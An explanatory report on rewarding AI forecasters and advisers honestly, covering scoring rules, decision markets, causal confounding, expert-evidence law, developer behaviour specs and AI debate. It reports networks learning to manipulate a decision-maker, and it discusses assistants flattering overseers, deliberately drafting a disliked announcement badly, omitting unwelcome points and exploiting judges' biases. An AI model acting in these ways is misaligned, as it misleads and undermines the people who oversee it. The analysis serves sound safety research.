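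Othman and Sandholm proved that if a board consults one forecaster and always takes the option whose forecast it likes best, no symmetric scoring rule is *quasi-strictly proper*, so choosing a different symmetric formula doesn't help. A symmetric rule stays the same if the outcome labels, such as success and failure, are swapped. Under a quasi-strictly proper rule, the forecaster does best only if the board ends up with the truly best option and an honest forecast for it, and the forecaster gains nothing by lying about the other options.

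With two outcomes, success and failure, a symmetric rule must reward an honest forecast of 0.25 as much on average as an honest forecast of 0.75, because swapping the outcome labels turns one into the other. But a forecaster will always want the board to take the best option only if it expects to earn more as the chance of success rises, so no symmetric rule can give it that preference.

The proof needs all of its conditions, and researchers have looked for ways around it by dropping them one at a time.

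### Letting a lottery decide

In the 2011 paper, Chen and colleagues drop the condition that the board always takes the best-looking option. Instead, the board reads the forecasts, gives every option some chance, say 0.95 for the one it prefers and 0.05 for the other, and draws one at random using those probabilities. The developer then divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the option drawn. The forecast for an option with a 5 percent chance is scored only if that option is drawn, and its score is then multiplied by 20.

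Since 0.05 × 20 is 1, each forecast counts once on average, whatever odds the board chose. In Othman and Sandholm's example, an honest forecaster now expects to score −0.693 for A and −0.562 for B, a total of −1.255. Reporting 0.20 for A lowers the expected total to −1.479. The lie still makes the board more likely to take B, but that no longer raises the forecaster's expected score.

The 2014 paper compares the board to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions she seldom picks unless those questions count for more when she does pick them.

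The lottery has to include every option, even those that look bad. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market that leaves out an option can't make honesty the uniquely best policy, because forecasters have no reason to be accurate about an option that nobody will test. They also show that including every option is enough if forecasters care only about their average score on each forecast and have no stake in the decision.

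This is a lot to ask of a board. If it makes 200 decisions in four years and gives its less favoured option a 5 percent chance each time, it will act against its own judgement about ten times. The one-in-ten draw used to score forecasts of the vote was much milder, because it withheld advice but left the board free to decide. The 2011 paper concedes that a manager who risks hiring the slower developer just to keep forecasters honest is "simply not credible".

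Lowering the odds makes the lottery easier to accept but the scores more variable. An option with a one-in-a-thousand chance needs a multiplier of 1,000, and the board's largest possible payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. If the largest payment before reweighting is $100 and the budget is $2,000, every option needs at least a 5 percent chance. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that moves this risk to a third party. A developer training a model scores it in points, so there is no budget to exceed, but the model will learn little from a 1,000-fold score it almost never sees. Hudson notes that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

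The lottery suits frequent, low-stakes, reversible choices, such as which of two test suites to run first. Few boards would release software they believed to be dangerous just because the lottery picked that option.

### Paying a forecaster who has a stake

None of this helps if the forecaster cares which option the board takes. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely and hire a banquet hall otherwise. She asks the local weather forecaster, who has a reason to predict rain because he is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if she hires the hall.

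Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster an ordinary proper score minus whatever he gains from the mayor's decision. If the kickback is worth $50 to him, she pays him $50 less whenever she hires the hall. The two venues are then worth the same to him, and he does best by reporting the true chance of rain. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal for such a forecaster has this form. The mayor doesn't have to tell him her threshold in advance, as long as she promises to make the deduction.

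But the forecaster might refuse these terms. If he thinks the mayor will probably hire the hall without his forecast, he may prefer to say nothing and collect his $50. To be sure of his cooperation, she may have to pay him as much as the full difference between what he would gain from the decision he likes best and from the one he likes least. Boutilier therefore advises choosing experts whose stake is small, whose interests match the decision-maker's, or whom she can order to take part. An AI assistant would presumably be in the last group.

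The mayor also has to know how much he stands to gain. If she knows each gain only to within a $10 range, he can profit by at most $20 from lying, or $10 if she always deducts the same point in the range, such as the middle. A slightly false forecast also does her little harm, because it changes her decision only when the true chance of rain is near her threshold, where she hardly minds which venue she gets.

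An assistant might have a stake in the board's decision because its developer gives it bonus points for memos the board accepts. The developer knows the size of the bonus and could deduct it, although it would be simpler not to give it to a forecaster. A general inclination towards caution, picked up in training, would distort forecasts in the same way, but nobody knows how many points to deduct to correct for it.

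The scheme also doesn't solve Othman and Sandholm's problem. The mayor's choice of where to hold her ceremony doesn't affect whether it rains, so she can always check the forecast, and Boutilier assumes this throughout. The review board could use his rule for a question like "Will the rival product launch this month?" if its own decision wouldn't affect the answer. But it could check a forecast of the chance of an outage after release only if the release went ahead.

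### Paying for results

A board that mainly wants good advice could ask one expert which option to take, instead of asking for a forecast of every option, then take that option and pay the expert according to the outcome. Othman and Sandholm's result doesn't rule this out, because the payment treats success and failure differently. Chen and colleagues suggest offering the expert a percentage of the profit, and show that schemes of this type work without a lottery for any decision-maker who wants the highest expected value.

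Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) work out in *Decision Scoring Rules* what else the adviser can be made to reveal. Suppose the board rates results on a ten-point scale. A release without an outage is worth 10, a delay without one is worth 9, and an outage lowers either value by 9. With an outage chance of 0.30 for release and 0.10 for delay, release is worth 7.3 on average and delay 8.1. The adviser recommends an option and predicts its value, *m*. When the actual value, *y*, is known, the adviser receives *m* × *y* − *m*²/2, a simple case of their rule.

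If the recommended option is really worth *v* on average and the adviser predicts *m*, the adviser's expected reward is *m* × *v* − *m*²/2. This is highest when *m* equals *v*, so the adviser should predict honestly. An honest prediction earns *v*²/2 on average, which rises with *v* as long as values are positive, so the adviser should also recommend the best option. Recommending delay and predicting 8.1 earns 32.8 on average, while recommending release and predicting 7.3 earns 26.6.

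Oesterheld and Conitzer explain such rules as a sale of shares in the board's project. Each share pays the value of the result and costs a little more than the one before. An adviser who thinks a share is worth 8.1 keeps buying until the price reaches 8.1, so the size of the purchase reveals the estimate. Owning shares also makes the adviser want the project to go well.

But the board learns little else about the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no rule that always rewards the best recommendation can also strictly reward honesty about any other feature of the outcome, such as how likely a particular failure is. If minor faults are possible as well as serious outages, a value of 8.1 could mean a small chance of a serious outage or a near certainty of minor faults, and the board might want to prepare differently for each.

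The reason is the same one that undermined the conditional forecasts. Suppose the best option could lead to any of four results with equal probability, and another option is certain to lead to a bad result. Under a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, an honest forecaster expects to score 0.25 on the best option and a perfect 1 on the bad option. Any reward for predicting the details therefore gives the adviser an incentive to favour options whose details are predictable.

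The scheme works well when the board knows things the adviser doesn't. The adviser can submit a plan such as "delay if the engineers have found a serious fault, otherwise release", and the board applies it to what it has seen. The rules can also reward the adviser for honestly forecasting what the board has seen.

When a board has several advisers, none of them may profit if the project fails, so the board can't let one of them bet against the project. It also can't pay advisers in proportion to how much they changed its mind, as a prediction market does, so an adviser with nothing useful to add still gets a share.

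The largest practical difficulty is setting *y*, because somebody has to put a value on the result. Hudson objects that this is often hard and that an outcome can change what the decision-maker values or how honestly they report it. If *y* is the rating that board members give the decision a month later, the assistant also gains by leaving them pleased with it, whether through fewer outages or through flattery.

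### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson keeps the symmetric rule and a board that always takes its preferred option, but adds a second forecaster. Both forecast the outcome of every option. After the board acts, each receives its own score minus the other's, so the two rewards always add up to zero.

An option that is easy to predict raises both forecasters' scores equally, and subtracting one score from the other cancels the gain, so neither forecaster has any reason to steer the board towards it. A forecaster can come out ahead only by predicting the results of the option the board chooses more accurately than its rival does.

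Two forecasters could still be wrong in the same way. Suppose both report 0.20 for option A in Othman and Sandholm's example, and 0.25 for B. The board takes B and both earn zero. Hudson's solution is for the board to judge each option by the more favourable of its two forecasts. Either forecaster can then make the board take A by switching to an honest 0.50 for it. The honest forecaster's expected score is −0.693 and its rival's is −0.916, so the honest one earns 0.223 on average.

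The general proof is similar. In equilibrium, neither forecaster can gain by changing its report alone, and both must expect a score of exactly zero. If they underrated the best option, one of them could report it honestly, get it chosen and expect to score above zero. If they overrated a poor option, one of them could do the same by correcting its own forecast while the board still believed the other. Neither can happen in equilibrium, so in every equilibrium the board takes the best option and both forecasts for that option are honest.

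Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with this property must have the zero-sum form, so a developer is unlikely to get these incentives by accident.

The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, or at least share the same beliefs. The board must also be willing to believe the rosier forecast even when the two disagree sharply, which many boards would find reckless. With exactly two forecasters, the board can instead average their forecasts if its preferences satisfy a standard condition that expected-value maximisers always meet.

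Incentives for honesty also remain weak for the options the board rejects, because lying about them usually doesn't affect a forecaster's reward. A bad enough lie is risky, since a rival could get that option chosen and beat the forecaster who lied. If the board wants firmer guarantees, it can choose at random among the options it finds acceptable. Hudson shows that forecasters then do best by being honest about every option that has some chance of being chosen. Unlike the lottery in the 2011 paper, this one can leave out an option that looks catastrophic.

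The options also need to be specific. Hudson describes a professor who asks for forecasts about several restaurants but not about the dishes. A forecaster can still influence what the professor orders by predicting that the meal will disappoint. Similarly, if "delay" could mean two weeks or eight, a forecast about delay may affect which length the board picks.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences mostly chose the actions whose forecasts it liked best. The training let each network adjust its forecasts to influence that choice, so the networks had ample opportunity to learn to manipulate the decision-maker.

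The networks trained on ordinary accuracy became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, because they steered the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy kept rising, and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

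In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a network removed the manipulation faster and more completely than taking away the reward for it. These results held under several changes to the setup, including a switch to the Brier score. But the networks produced only lists of probabilities, so the experiments didn't test manipulation through written advice or flattery.

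### Deciding which outcomes to forecast

All of these schemes start from a list of outcomes that someone else has drawn up. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) uses a choice between keeping an old software system and deploying a new one to show that such a list can mislead a board even if every probability on it is honest.

| Outcome | Value | Old system | New system |
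|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

If the report lists all four outcomes separately, the old system is worth 7.6 on average and the new one 7.45, so the board should keep the old one. Merging the top two rows doesn't change this. But if the report also merges the two kinds of failure, and the board treats them as equally likely, the old system appears to be worth 7.4 and the new one 7.75. The board would then deploy the new system without noticing that its failures are mostly major.

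A forecaster usually knows better than the board which distinctions matter, so the board would benefit from rewarding it for the shortest report that leaves out nothing important. Hudson and colleagues prove that, in general, no scoring rule can do this with a single forecaster. The vaguest report would have to score highest, or the forecaster would never give it when it was sufficient, but then the forecaster could get the highest score by always giving that report, even when it left out something important.

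Two forecasters can settle how finely to divide the outcomes. The first proposes a list, and the second may split any item on it further. The first scores between 0 and 1 point, with more for a simpler list. But if a split changes the board's decision, the first loses four points to the second, more than it could gain by simplifying. The first therefore makes the list as simple as it can without omitting a distinction that would change the decision. In the software example, it would list minor and major failures separately.

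In one variant, the first forecaster can reply with a further split that changes the decision back. This rewards the shortest list that leads to the right decision, but that list can leave out too much. In the software example, the board keeps the old system when it sees no difference, so the shortest such list has a single item, "something will happen", and the board would make the right decision without learning anything from the forecast.

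In one experiment, researchers trained a model to reveal as few pixels as possible of a handwritten digit to a second model, which had to identify the digit. The first model learned to show about 35 of the image's 784 pixels, and the second still identified more than 98.5 percent of the digits correctly.

Another experiment is closer to the board's work. Claude Opus 5 saw two programs and proposed tests, and Claude Sonnet 5 had to pick the better program from the tests alone. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Insisting on brevity cut this to just under two but made the tests less useful. Prompts that described the scoring game produced shorter sets that also led to better choices than the ordinary prompts did. Nobody played the game in this version, so the result shows that the description makes a good instruction, but not that the incentive works. When the researchers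 trained eight open models on the game's rewards, six began to propose fewer tests, mostly with little loss of accuracy.

### When the board's choice is itself evidence

A conditional forecast can be honest and accurate and still mislead the board if the choice it assumes is also evidence about the system, as when a release would suggest that Thursday's tests came back clean. This can even make the worse option look better. Suppose a fifth of the systems that come before the board have a serious flaw. The board learns about the flaws from the engineers, but the forecaster can't see them. The board delays every flawed system and releases every sound one. The chance of an incident depends on the board's choice and whether the system is flawed, as follows.

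| | Flawed systems | Sound systems | All systems, if the board always did this | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10% | 1% | 2.8% | 10% |
| Release | 40% | 2% | 9.6% | 2% |

Delay makes every system safer. But in the records, incidents followed 10 percent of delays and only 2 percent of releases, because the board delays only the systems that were dangerous to begin with. Anyone relying on these records would wrongly conclude that releasing is five times as safe. The fourth column gives the effect of each choice on the average system, weighting flawed systems at 20 percent and sound ones at 80 percent. By that measure, delay is clearly safer.

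A proper scoring rule makes this worse. Among the systems the board releases, 2 percent have incidents, so a forecast of 0.02 gets the best (lowest) average Brier score, 0.0196. Reporting the causal figure of 0.096 would score 0.0254. Scoring two forecasters against each other doesn't help, because the one that reports 0.02 would win.

A forecast of the decision can distort a forecast of its consequences. An assistant that knows the board releases only sound systems will put the chance of an incident "if the board releases" at 2 percent, while one that doesn't know how the board decides will put it at 9.6 percent. So the better the assistant is at predicting the board, the further its answer drifts from the risk of an average release. A board member who has just heard about a serious flaw may read "2 percent" and vote for a release that has a 40 percent chance of going wrong.

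The board can instruct the forecaster to ignore what a release would reveal by asking for the chance of an incident "if a coin toss settled on release". It can also withhold its past votes and the forecast of Friday's vote from the instance that forecasts outages.

Better still, the board can share what it has seen. The causal averages of 2.8 and 9.6 percent would be the right figures only if the board couldn't tell flawed systems from sound ones. It can, so it needs separate figures for each. Its habit of delaying only flawed systems leads to incidents in 3.6 percent of cases. Delaying every system would lower that to 2.8 percent but hold up four sound systems for every flawed one, so the board may well be right to keep doing what it does now.

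### The argument over futarchy

The same problem is central to a long dispute about *futarchy*, Hanson's proposal to govern by decision markets. A government would define a measure of welfare, let people bet on how each policy would affect it, and adopt the policy with the higher forecast welfare.

In 2015 a blogger writing as Anders_H argued in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* that such markets estimate the wrong kind of probability, and gave a hypothetical presidential election in which this leads futarchy to the wrong choice. The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), compared conditional markets to observational studies, which can find that people who take a vitamin are healthier without showing that the vitamin made them so. A later post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, explains that bets on what happens if a policy passes are refunded if it doesn't,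 so traders estimate what the world will look like if they observe the policy passing. This can differ from what the policy would cause. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that confusing the two is enough by itself to cripple futarchy.

Hanson acknowledged the problem in his early slides, *Conditional Markets*, which list "decision selection bias" among the potential difficulties. His post *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates it with a company's share price if it keeps or dismisses its chief executive. He titled his reply to Dynomight *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. He thinks the bias should be rare when the market itself or its traders control the decision, and that prices conditional on randomly made decisions avoid it.

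Both of Hanson's answers are sound within limits. The bias arises only when the decision reflects information that the forecasters lack. If a market with all the relevant information picks the policy automatically, the choice adds no information. If the board in the example had decided some cases by lottery, incidents would have followed 2.8 percent of the delays and 9.6 percent of the releases in those cases, and forecasters scored on those cases would have had to report those rates.

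But a review board with an AI assistant is close to the worst case for the first answer. The board makes the decision, talks to people the assistant never meets, and sees the last test results after the assistant has finished. The critics' objection applies in full unless the board passes that information on or accepts a lottery. Whether the flaw is fundamental or minor depends largely on how much the decision-maker knows that the forecasters don't.

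### Separate rewards for the forecaster and the adviser

For the board's conditional forecasts, the most promising arrangement is Hudson's pair of forecasters, with both seeing the board's information and the question worded to exclude what the vote would reveal. If the board can tolerate a lottery, the reweighted score gives stronger guarantees, because it covers every option and doesn't need two forecasters with the same beliefs. Boutilier's deduction is a useful addition when a forecaster has a known stake and the board's decision can't affect the event.

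The adviser that writes the memo should have a share in the result, along the lines Oesterheld and Conitzer describe. Its reward should depend on how the decision turned out for the board rather than on whether members liked the memo, and the outcome should be measured as late and as concretely as possible.

Using a single reward to train one assistant to both forecast and advise creates a conflict. Its forecasts are most trustworthy when it has nothing to gain from the board's choice, but then it has no reason to find the best option or argue for it well. Hudson's forecasters come closest to doing both jobs, since the board ends up with the best option and an honest forecast for it. However, this requires the forecasters to have the same information and no stake of their own, and their reward gives them no reason to write a useful memo.

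A developer could compromise by rewarding the assistant with the value of the result on the ten-point scale, minus a multiple *w* of its Brier score for the option it recommends. Suppose the chance of an outage is 0.12 after release and 0.04 after delay. Release is then worth 8.92 and delay 8.64, so the board should release. But the result of delay is easier to predict, so its expected Brier score is 0.067 lower. If *w* is more than about 4.2, recommending delay earns the assistant a higher expected reward.

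With *w* set to 1, the board can lose at most a quarter of a point this way, because the expected Brier score of an honest yes-or-no forecast never exceeds 0.25. But the incentive to forecast well is weak, since an error of ten percentage points lowers the assistant's expected reward by only 0.01. The assistant also still has no reason to be honest about the option it advises against. A developer might accept these weaknesses for minor decisions. Separate rewards are safer for larger ones, but they probably require separately trained models, because two instances of one model share whatever it learned from either reward.

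## Presenting forecasts and recommendations to the overseer

Suppose the developer has trained honest forecasters and a separate adviser. They have produced estimates of the chance of an outage, a recommendation to delay and two forecasts of Friday's vote, and somebody has to decide what to show the board. Courts have long dealt with a similar problem. Judges and juries need opinions from people who know more than they do, and in English and American trials one side usually chooses and pays the expert.

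### What courts require of experts

The best-known English list of an expert's duties comes from *The Ikarian Reefer*, a 1993 shipping case. The ship had run aground and burned off West Africa, and the insurers believed the owners had arranged it. Mr Justice Cresswell thought some of the experts had misunderstood their job and made the trial longer, so he set out what they owed the court. Expert evidence should be independent of the needs of the litigation, and an expert should never act as an advocate. Experts should state the facts and assumptions behind an opinion, including facts that count against it. They should admit when a question lies outside their field, call an opinion provisional if the data are thin, and tell the other side promptly if they change their minds. (The Court of Appeal later reversed his findings about the ship but approved the list.)

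Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules made much of this binding in the civil courts of England and Wales. Under rule 35.3, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to whoever instructs or pays them. The report must state the substance of the expert's instructions. If opinion in the field varies, the report must also summarise the range of opinion and give reasons for the expert's own view.

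These rules are meant to stop a court from mistaking a hired advocate for a neutral expert. The board could make the same mistake, since the team that wants a release may also have written the assistant's instructions. But a duty to be independent relies on an expert's conscience and fear of consequences. A judge can criticise an expert by name, and since a 2011 Supreme Court decision a client can sue its own expert for negligence. An assistant has no career to lose, and a statement that its duty is to the board is just another instruction in its prompt. The duties of disclosure suit assistants much better, because a board member can check whether a report lists its assumptions without knowing how the model produced it.

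In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the judge to screen expert testimony before the jury relies on it. The side offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. The rule is meant to keep out confident but unsupported opinions. The same concern applies to language models, which write equally fluently whether their data are good or bad. The board has no judge, so an auditor would have to check the assistant's record before its numbers go out. The requirement that methods be applied reliably to the case is easy to overlook, but a forecaster with an excellent record on routine updates may be poor at forecasting a first release to hospitals.

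Rule 704 generally allows opinions on the question the jury has to answer. The one exception is that in a criminal case, an expert may not say whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime or the defence requires. Congress added this exception in 1984, after a jury that had heard contradictory psychiatric testimony found John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan, not guilty by reason of insanity. The worry was that experts would present a legal or moral judgement as a medical one.

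A board that asks for a recommendation wants an opinion on the question it has to answer, so it would make no sense to ban one. The assistant can offer 0.30 and 0.10 as expert estimates of the chance of an outage. The worry still applies to its view that an outage would be more than five times as bad as a four-week wait, because that is a judgement about what matters, on which the assistant has no more authority than the members do.

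Rule 706 allows a judge to appoint an expert, whom either side may question, so that the court can hear an opinion from someone neither side hired. The committee that drafted the rule expected the mere possibility of an appointment to have a sobering effect on the parties' own experts. It also noted a fear that court-appointed experts acquire an "aura of infallibility" they don't deserve. This is a good reason to be careful about calling an AI adviser neutral, since people may accept an opinion from a machine with an official title that they would question if it came from a colleague.

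The assistant's position most closely resembles that of a lawyer who is also a witness. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.7 bars a lawyer from arguing a case at trial if the lawyer is likely to be a necessary witness, unless the testimony concerns an uncontested matter or the lawyer's own services, or losing the lawyer would cause the client substantial hardship. The official comment explains that a witness testifies from personal knowledge, while an advocate comments on evidence that others have given. When one person does both, it may be unclear whether a statement is proof or an analysis of the proof. Similarly, when an assistant tells its overseer "You will probably want to delay," it is unclear whether the statement is a forecast or a recommendation.

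When a lawyer is likely to be called as a witness, Model Rule 3.7 lets another lawyer from the same firm argue the case unless that would create a conflict of interest. Using one instance of a model to forecast and another to advise is a similar arrangement, but the roles are less separate because two instances of one model have far more in common than two lawyers at one firm.

### Whether neutral experts stay neutral

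It is hard to tell from real cases whether experts lean towards the side that pays them, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them. To avoid this problem, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. The researchers deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others into believing they were working for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two widely used tests of how dangerous someone is likely to be.

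Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average prosecution-side expert rated an offender as more dangerous than about 80 percent of defence-side experts did.

That was the largest effect, and Murrie and colleagues conclude only that some experts show this allegiance. They also didn't test whether signing an English-style declaration would have helped. But these experts' professional ethics already called for impartiality, and their scores still shifted, so a declared duty of neutrality is not enough.

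Law students who have argued one side of a case make biased predictions, but just believing that someone had hired them was enough to shift these experts' scores. An assistant could pick up a similar belief from a line in its prompt such as "you support the release team", or from the name of the person who sent the file. Nobody has shown that this would shift its forecasts as much as it shifted the experts' scores, but removing the line is easy.

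### Changing how the expert is hired

Courts can also use a single expert who is independent of both sides, instead of relying on the expert's good intentions. American judges seldom appoint one under Rule 706, but English judges can direct both sides to instruct a *single joint expert*. The board could easily do the same by having the release team and the testers agree on the assistant's instructions. A joint expert still has opinions, though, and the court may have nobody else who knows enough to challenge them.

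Another way is to question opposing experts together, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing". The judge works through a list of disagreements, and each expert can comment on the other's answers. English courts can also order the experts to meet beforehand and write down where they agree, where they don't and why. An expert who is tempted to exaggerate knows that the other expert will notice.

Suppose one model gives a 0.30 chance of an outage after a release and another gives 0.24. A list of their reasons might show that the first counts a fault that the second treats as harmless, and an engineer could look into that. But the models should record their forecasts before they see each other's. Language models often abandon correct answers when contradicted, so otherwise they may agree only because one changed its answer to match the other.

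The legal scholar Christopher Robertson proposed a third way in *Blind Expertise* (2010). An intermediary chooses the expert, who reviews the case without knowing which side asked. The results of Murrie and colleagues support this fairly directly, because the experts' beliefs about who had hired them changed their scores. Blinding is much easier with an AI system than with a person, who may recognise the law firm or guess the side from how it words its questions.

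Blinding doesn't help if the side that asked for a recommendation can discard those it doesn't like. Suppose a blinded assistant recommends release in 20 percent of runs on the same file. A release team that runs it five times has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one recommendation to release, and the board might see only that one. Somebody outside the team should therefore run the assistant, and the report should state how many times they ran it and what it recommended each time.

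### The stalled rule on machine evidence

*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a gap in the federal rules on machine-generated evidence that the judiciary's committee has been trying to fill. Rule 702, which covers expert testimony, applies if an expert witness relies on an AI system. It doesn't clearly apply if a party offers the system's output without an expert, for example through a witness who ran a facial recognition program but doesn't know how it works. The committee's proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's four requirements to such output.

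The committee published the proposal in August 2025, and it drew more than 70 written comments, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. They disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admitted without an expert to explain it. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It rewrote the draft to cover only artificial intelligence and to require an expert unless there was other convincing proof of reliability, such as validation tests. It also planned to have technology experts examine the draft in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version at least three years from taking effect.

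The committee met in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). Rule 707's prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules. A new draft would need another round of public comment, and the parent committee that approves publication next meets on January 5, 2027 (PRIA, 2026, *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*). Ontario may adopt rules on AI evidence first. Its Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

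A review board can already use the checklist in the notes to the American draft. A judge would consider whether the training data represent the people or things in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether someone could reproduce the output from its records, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it. The draft also suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

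The draft's definition of artificial intelligence covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" without distinguishing between them. That may be fine for deciding which systems the rule covers, but validation tests suit forecasts better than recommendations, so the board should ask for test results on the forecasts and for the reasons behind the recommendation.

Furman and the law professor Jeffrey Bellin also disagree about how to treat a machine's statements. Courts generally exclude hearsay, a witness's account of what someone else said, because nobody can cross-examine the absent person. Furman thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI, since the cure for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Bellin points out that no evidence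 rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. He would extend the hearsay rule to such testimony, treating it like testimony about what another person said, and courts would admit some AI statements under the existing exceptions.

The board can question its assistant, but a model's explanation of its answer isn't reliable evidence of what produced that answer. Bellin's concern also applies when a member says at the meeting, "the assistant told me a release would be fine", because the others can't tell what the member asked or how much the member had already told it. The board could require members to bring the written exchange.

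### What AI developers ask of their models

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, and these rules address forecasting and advising more directly than evidence law does. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should give honest opinions instead of telling people what they want to hear. Claude should point out when a course of action seems mistaken, then respect the decision of the people it works for. It should also avoid taking high-stakes autonomous actions that they have prohibited or would prohibit if asked.

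To apply the phrase "would prohibit if asked," Claude has to forecast what its overseers would decide about something nobody has asked them about, and that forecast determines what Claude may do. A model that wants to go ahead benefits from predicting that the overseers wouldn't object, and if nobody ever asks them, nobody will find out if the prediction was wrong. So in important cases, the model should ask them.

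In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, its guidelines for model behaviour, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. In versions from 2025, the model was supposed to point out briefly when a conversation was heading against the user's longer-term goals, and then respect the user's choice.

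The word "ordinarily" leaves some room for guessing. Suppose the board tells the assistant to draft Friday's release announcement, and the assistant infers that members who value reliability would, on reflection, want a delay. If it drafts the announcement slowly or badly for that reason, it has replaced the board's decision with its own forecast. It should draft the announcement properly and tell the board that a release seems to conflict with what members have said about reliability.

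Forethought's draft guidance on decision advice combines prediction with advocacy. It recommends that an AI raise a consideration if a person with integrity would feel they ought to mention it, but not if the AI expects the user to find the point preachy, agenda-driven or irrelevant. It also recommends that the AI question how the user has framed a decision, unless it expects the user to find this frustrating. In both cases, the user may never hear a point because the AI predicts they would react badly to it.

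When a board leans towards release, most of the points its members would find preachy are points against release. An assistant that predicted their reactions perfectly and left those points out would give them a one-sided memo, even if it wasn't trying to persuade anyone. Forethought limits this problem by making the AI more willing to speak up as the stakes rise. A safer rule for a board would let the assistant use the forecast to decide how to word objections, but not whether to include them.

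In one of Forethought's examples, a senator's aide asks an AI which health bills to prioritise, and explains that the senator wants bills that can pass and will be popular in her state. In the suggested reply, the AI picks out the bills that fit those aims. Then, with the words "One thing I'll flag separately", it raises a pandemic preparedness bill, says that the bill probably doesn't fit those aims, and explains why it could matter enormously anyway. The AI argues for the bill without exaggerating its chances, and the aide can easily tell the forecast from the argument.

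### Two advocates instead of one adviser

As well as using neutral advice, courts let each side's advocate attack the other's case, and some AI researchers have proposed doing the same with AI advisers. In *Advisor games*, Christiano imagines two advisers that each propose a decision to a human judge. One tries to help the judge do well and the other tries to make the judge do badly, and the judge doesn't know which is which. If the judge can do well whatever the hostile adviser tries, the judge understands, in Christiano's sense, why the good decision is good. In a medical version, two systems would argue for different diagnoses, citing past cases and finding faults in each other's reasoning.

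Christiano admits that the game has a glaring flaw, because the judge can do well without understanding anything about the decision itself. Suppose the judge already trusts some algorithm, and the helpful adviser uses it. When the advisers disagree about the algorithm's output, the judge can narrow the disagreement to a single step, check that step, and follow whichever adviser ran the algorithm correctly. On the review board, this would mean finding out which memo came from the company's approved assistant and voting with it.

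A judge could also succeed by believing the more eloquent adviser, as long as that happens to be the helpful one. Christiano therefore wants the hostile adviser to have all the information that went into building the helpful one. Suttle and Lillis found that skilled advocates sway language-model judges, so if the board wants two memos, the same model should write both from the same file and at the same length.

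When two advocates are evenly matched, one can still win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, by adding jargon, fallacies or extra length, or by relying on information the judge had heard early. Each of 369 people then read one debate and chose a culprit.

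The rewriting shifted choices towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six language-model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so a typical attempt would probably have less effect. But they didn't tailor the arguments to individual readers, as an assistant with information about the board's members could.

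Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. This gap may partly reflect which mysteries were harder, rather than an advantage to speaking first, because the researchers used only one speaking order for each story. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two.

Only 30 percent of participants correctly identified which side had used the technique. Those who did chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Spotting the technique may have protected them from it, but participants answered the question about bias after choosing a culprit, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

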